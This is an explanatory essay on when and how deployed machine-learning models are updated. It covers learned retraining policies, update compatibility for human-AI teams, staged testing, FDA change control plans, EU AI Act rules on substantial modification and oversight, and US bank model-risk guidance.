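In one test, a model had to predict which flights in a stream of 120,000 would arrive more than 15 minutes late. A learned update policy achieved an F1 score of 0.207, compared with 0.172 for updating after every tenth batch, and reduced total update time by 88%, from 2.3 seconds to 0.3.

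But the underlying model was close to useless. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on late and punctual flights, was 51%, and guessing gives 50%. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight will be late would give an F1 score of 0.30, higher than any policy in the comparison achieved. Valli V and Ji acknowledge that the model was weak but argue that the comparison is still informative because all the policies used the same model. It is doubtful whether a policy that saves two seconds on such a model would work as well on a useful one.

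The second experiment is more informative because it shows how much the policy depends on the goal people set. The algorithm made about eight updates when the researchers rewarded improvements in F1. When they rewarded accuracy instead, it made 169, and the F1 score fell from 0.229 to 0.181.

### Actions missing from every list

| Method | Actions it can choose |
|---|---|
| Mahadevan and Mathioudakis | Keep or retrain |
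| Regol and colleagues | Keep or retrain |
| Rahman and Tabassum | Do nothing, recalibrate, retrain, or do both |
| Lamaakal and colleagues | Do nothing, recalibrate, adapt, request labels, retrain, roll back, hand cases to people |
| Valli V and Ji | Postpone or fine-tune |

None of these methods can decide to add an input, change the architecture or withdraw the system. In the test with animal photographs, retraining could change the architecture, but a random search picked the new one from 188 options and the method decided only when to retrain. Handing cases to people restricts the model's use, but someone still has to decide whether to withdraw it. Experts could include any of these responses in the scenarios that Leest and colleagues propose, but they would have to think of them in advance.

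These actions are hard to automate because a rule needs an estimate of what each one would achieve. Past records can show how much retraining usually helps, but not how much adding an unrecorded input would help. At the kiosk, a good cost-based rule would stop retraining once the records showed that it no longer helped. The forecasts would stay just as wrong, and nobody would receive a warning. A simple safeguard would be to alert a person whenever retraining recovers much less accuracy than expected.

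Automated rules apply the same standard every day, react at night, and don't start ignoring alarms after repeated false ones. People tend to overreact to recent results, as the winners of the electricity competition did. But a person may know the cause of a shift, such as a lockdown, before its effects appear in the data.

Engineers should automate routine retraining where labels arrive quickly and are reliable, and call in someone who knows the business when the shift is sudden or retraining stops helping. If the model influences its own labels, an automated rule also needs an independent check, because the rule could otherwise keep choosing a model with a misleadingly good score.

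### A better model and a worse team

All these methods judge an update by the model's own performance. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues point out in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make a model more accurate but make a person and the model perform worse together. The person has learned when to trust the old model, and what they learned may be wrong for the new one.

Suppose a doctor uses a model to assess 60 routine cases and 40 unusual ones. The model is right on all the routine cases but only half of the unusual ones. The doctor, who is right 80% of the time by herself, has learned to accept its answers on routine cases and to judge unusual cases without it. An update then makes the model right on all the unusual cases but wrong on six routine ones.

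| | Routine cases correct | Unusual cases correct | Model alone | Doctor with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 20 | 80 | 92 |
| New model, old habits | 54 | 40 | 94 | 86 |
| New model, new habits | 54 | 40 | 94 | 94 |

The model's accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, but the team's falls from 92% to 86% until the doctor changes her habits. She may not notice the problem for a while, because 54 of the 60 routine answers are still right. If engineers retrain the model every week, the kinds of cases it gets wrong may change again before she has learned which they are.

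Engineers can measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Here the share is 74 of 80, or 92.5%. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an earlier method that increases this share by adding an extra penalty, during training, for mistakes the old model did not make. But a more compatible update may be less accurate overall. The paper adapts the penalty to individual users. One version improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one group of users and made it 21% worse for another.

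People may also have to adjust when a familiar product's software changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) cites a news report that Tesla's over-the-air updates were confusing some owners. Telling users what has changed would help, but engineers can do this only if they have compared the old and new versions case by case, because an average score does not show which answers have become unreliable.

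### Testing everything around the model

Other software can depend on a model's old behaviour just as users do. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud score above 0.8, a limit that its staff chose when the model exaggerated the risk. After retraining, the model correctly gives many of the same payments a score of 0.6, and the bank stops blocking them. The model has improved, but more fraud gets through until someone changes the limit. Rahman and Tabassum note that such a change may also need approval from a lender's risk committee.

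Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers who described similar dependencies. One model used an input that sorted numbers into ranges, and the ranges became useless as the data changed. Retraining the model alone would not have corrected the ranges. At another company, engineers had each made their own copy of the evaluation program, so they disagreed about whether an update was good enough. The company then introduced a common test.

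Many of the teams released updates in stages. They first ran the new model without showing anyone its predictions, then gave it to a small share of users, and finally to everyone. The first stage can reveal technical faults and large changes in the predictions, but not how people will react to them. To test a recommendation system, a team has to show the new version to some users and measure what the company cares about, such as how many of them subscribe.

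A self-driving car company also tested particular cases, such as pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts, because a good average score could hide a dangerous failure. Several teams added each new failure to their tests so that a later update would not bring it back.

Thorough testing can take longer than the shift lasts. One engineer said that trying out a new input took more than three months, and that some ideas no longer made sense by the end because users had changed their behaviour. A team that retrains every day can't repeat the full process each time, but it can run automatic checks on the whole system after every update and keep the long trials for new inputs, new architectures and unusually large changes in the predictions.

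## Who may change a deployed system: rules for medicine, banking and the European Union

A web shop can retrain its recommendation model whenever its engineers are satisfied with the tests. A company that sells software for reading X-rays must also satisfy outside reviewers, sometimes again after each important change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software before it goes on sale. In the European Union, the developer will have to show, often to an outside assessor, that the software meets the requirements of the AI Act. American banks mostly rely on their own staff to check their models, with guidance from regulators.

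### Permission for changes that nobody has made yet

A manufacturer needs FDA's authorisation to sell most medical devices that use AI. It normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. At the end of 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and is submitted with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

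FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact. FDA issued the current edition in August 2025, and it recommends the same three parts.

In the description, the manufacturer lists each change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance. The 2024 edition recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will make each change, how often changes will occur, and whether all customers will receive the same version. Hospitals can receive different versions if the plan explains which local conditions justify them.

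The protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates, and it sets in advance the standard for passing each test. If an updated model fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and abandon the change. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep the test data away from the model's developers.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose the original model detects 90% of cases, and a plan allows each update to lose up to two percentage points compared with the version before it. After five updates that each lose the full two points, the model would detect only 80% without failing a test. If the same limit also applied to the comparison with the original, the second of these updates would fail.

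In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

FDA's guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But if a manufacturer departs from a plan that FDA has authorised, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

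### What can change without a new submission

According to the FDA, a plan may allow a manufacturer to retrain a model on new data of the same kind, accept images from other makes of scanner, or add a limited new type of input, such as age. The manufacturer may also improve the model for a group of patients on whom it previously had too little data. If the manufacturer justifies each change, it can also change the architecture, such as the number of layers in a network. A plan can therefore cover some reconfiguration as well as resumed training.

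The device has to keep its intended use and, in general, its indications for use, which are the conditions and patients it is meant for. In one of FDA's invented examples of these limits, a manufacturer retrains an intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and the new model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because its plan contains no tests for predictions.

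In another case, the manufacturer of a model that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, a change FDA had authorised. But the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

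For 72% of the plans, they found all four elements they were looking for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Manufacturers can withhold trade secrets, so a plan may be complete even if the public record of it is not. But missing information makes it harder for a hospital to know what may change in a product it has bought.

Of the plans that specified how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use and 30% included direct correspondence, with some using several methods. A doctor who has learned when to trust the old model may not reread the instructions after an update.

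Dabek and colleagues say that the low number may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers are still unidentified. Timing may partly explain the number, because FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, two years into the three-year period. We also can't tell from the count how many manufacturers have used their plans, or whether they repaired their devices any faster.

### The EU's test for a substantial modification

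The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, calls a developer that sells a system under its own name the provider, and an organisation that uses the system the deployer. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before sale to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment.

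A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the 2024 text defines it as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's approach, but the article does not specify how precisely the provider has to describe a change.

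It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it by hand once a year. Recital 128, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes systems that continue to learn as adapting automatically, which suggests that a system retrained by hand does not count. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, although courts use them to interpret the articles. A provider that retrains by hand may not need Article 43(4) anyway, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

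The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I. These products include medical devices, according to National Law Review. Until then, changes to medical software in the EU fall under medical device law, which has its own rules on when a manufacturer must return to its notified body.

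Article 96 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The draft guidelines described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* instead cover which systems are high-risk and what the transparency rules require.

Under the 2024 text, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider might therefore put off a redesign that an outdated model needs.

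### Stopping a system and changing it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A European hospital would therefore have to stop using a dangerous high-risk system, while stopping the sepsis alert was optional for Michigan's hospital.

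Neither article gives these people the power to change the model. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate and supply the necessary information.

This could affect hospitals that train a purchased model on their own patients' data, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. If the provider had planned for local training in its initial assessment, the hospital would remain a deployer. Otherwise, the hospital could become legally responsible for the product after a few days' work by its data team.

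Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops, but again only in systems that continue to learn. Providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the "input for future operations". This wording fits a false alarm that comes true better than a correct warning that saves the patient, because a correct warning is not biased and changes the recorded outcome rather than the patient data the model receives as input. A regulator could interpret "input" to include training data, but the article is unclear on this point. Retraining by hand on the same records would create the same problem, even if the Act doesn't treat such a model as one that continues to learn.

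### One X-ray model, three changes

Suppose a company sells a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. It detects 90% of cases. A hospital then buys a new scanner whose images have a different contrast, and on these the model detects only 78%. The rules on modifications do not yet apply because nobody has changed the model, although the model's label may not cover the new scanner.

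Over the next few years, the company refits the model for the new scanner, adds the patient's age as an input, and finally rebuilds the model with a new architecture.

| Change | FDA, if the plan covers it | AI Act, if planned in the initial assessment | AI Act, if not planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit for the new scanner | No new submission if the model passes its tests | Not a substantial modification | Depends on whether it affects compliance |
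| Add age | No new submission if the model passes and its intended use stays the same | Not a substantial modification if the purpose stays the same | Depends on whether it affects compliance |
| New architecture | Allowed for specific, justified changes; unclear for a complete redesign | Probably not substantial, but the required detail is unclear | Probably substantial if it may affect compliance |

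The refit is the easiest case under FDA's rules. One of FDA's examples is a model that detects misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays. Its manufacturer can retrain it and extend it to additional X-ray machines under an authorised plan, without a new submission. The plan doesn't have to name every future device. In an example about skin images, a plan covers any phone or tablet whose camera meets minimum specifications, but the manufacturer would need a new submission to use a thermographic camera, which measures heat.

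Under the AI Act, an unplanned refit is harder to classify. If it raises detection on the new scanner from 78% to 89%, the company could argue that the refit restored compliance. A regulator could reply that any retraining affects accuracy, so the model needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance and does not mention improvements, while Recital 128 refers more broadly to changes that "may affect" compliance.

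Adding age seems straightforward because the FDA gives it as an example of a new input. The company still has to plan what the model should do when a patient's age is missing, and to test the model in different age groups. If the company also wants to sell the model for use in children, it is changing which patients the model is for. This would probably require a new submission in the United States, and a new assessment under the AI Act if it changes the intended purpose.

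The new architecture is the least certain case. FDA asks for a reason for each specific architecture change, such as a different number of layers or nodes. The company could plan to add two layers, but it could hardly justify in advance a type of network that did not yet exist. FDA's 2024 guidance does not define the point at which adjusting a network becomes replacing it.

In the EU, Recital 128 lists a new "software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The term could mean the structure of the neural network or how the programs in a larger system fit together. If it means only how the programs fit together, a network rebuilt for the same purpose with better accuracy would still raise the same question as the unplanned refit.

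### A shift that no plan names

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. The FDA aims to decide on most applications for such software within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. With an authorised plan, the company avoids this wait. The plan also sets the standard before anyone knows whether the new model will meet it, so the company cannot lower the standard to fit a disappointing result.

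The company still needs enough data to test the refitted model. If its plan requires 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and 2% of chest X-rays show one, the company needs about 20,000 images. One hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day could supply them in 100 days, and ten such hospitals could do so in ten days.

A serious objection is that a plan cannot cover a shift that nobody foresaw. In 2019, a company could have planned to retrain a sepsis model every year, but not to add a coronavirus test that did not yet exist. It also could not have obtained approval for "whatever changes an emergency requires", because FDA wants specific changes that it can evaluate. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission.

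A plan might encourage the wrong repair. If a company can refit its model without permission but needs a new submission to add an unplanned input, it may keep refitting when the problem is a missing input, as at the kiosk.

This objection shows a limit of plans, but it isn't a good reason to do without them. Without a plan, a manufacturer would need a new submission for every foreseeable change as well as the unforeseen one. Handling the unforeseen change still requires a way to stop or restrict the device and a regulator that can act quickly. FDA showed some flexibility in April 2020, when it said it would not object to certain limited changes to X-ray systems and image-analysis software made without prior clearance during the pandemic, as long as they did not create undue risk.

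### Independent validation inside a bank

American bank supervisors handled unforeseen changes differently, by asking each bank to maintain a group of people who could question any change to a model. Their 2011 guidance letter, SR 11-7, covered models used for purposes such as lending, pricing and measuring risk. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with enough influence to get a model changed.

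Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model were generally not supposed to be its developers or users. They were to check whether its design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. Monitoring was meant to show whether new products, customers or market conditions made it necessary to adjust, redevelop or replace the model.

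The 2011 letter also treated frequent overrides by staff, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as signs that a model probably needed revision. Suppose a model predicts that 24 of 200 small firms will default on their loans, and recommends rejecting all of them. Loan officers approve them anyway because they know that the firms have just won public contracts, and only eight default. A validator who sees these figures can ask the developers to add public contracts as an input.

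Supervisors also expected banks to validate models from outside suppliers, even when the banks could not see all the details, and to have a plan in case a supplier's model became unavailable. Michigan's hospital had a similar problem with Epic's sepsis model, but it had no comparable guidance from a supervisor.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced its earlier guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* says that the new guidance keeps the core of the old framework but is more explicitly risk-based and less prescriptive about matters such as validation and models from outside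 suppliers.

The FDIC has said that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Many banks will probably still keep an independent validation team, since a bad lending model loses them money. But validators who want to delay a profitable update can no longer warn that supervisors will criticise the bank simply for ignoring the guidance.

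Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance covers other AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore most uses of large language models. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems. In the meantime, a bank that replaces the language model behind its customer service has to decide for itself who should check the new version.
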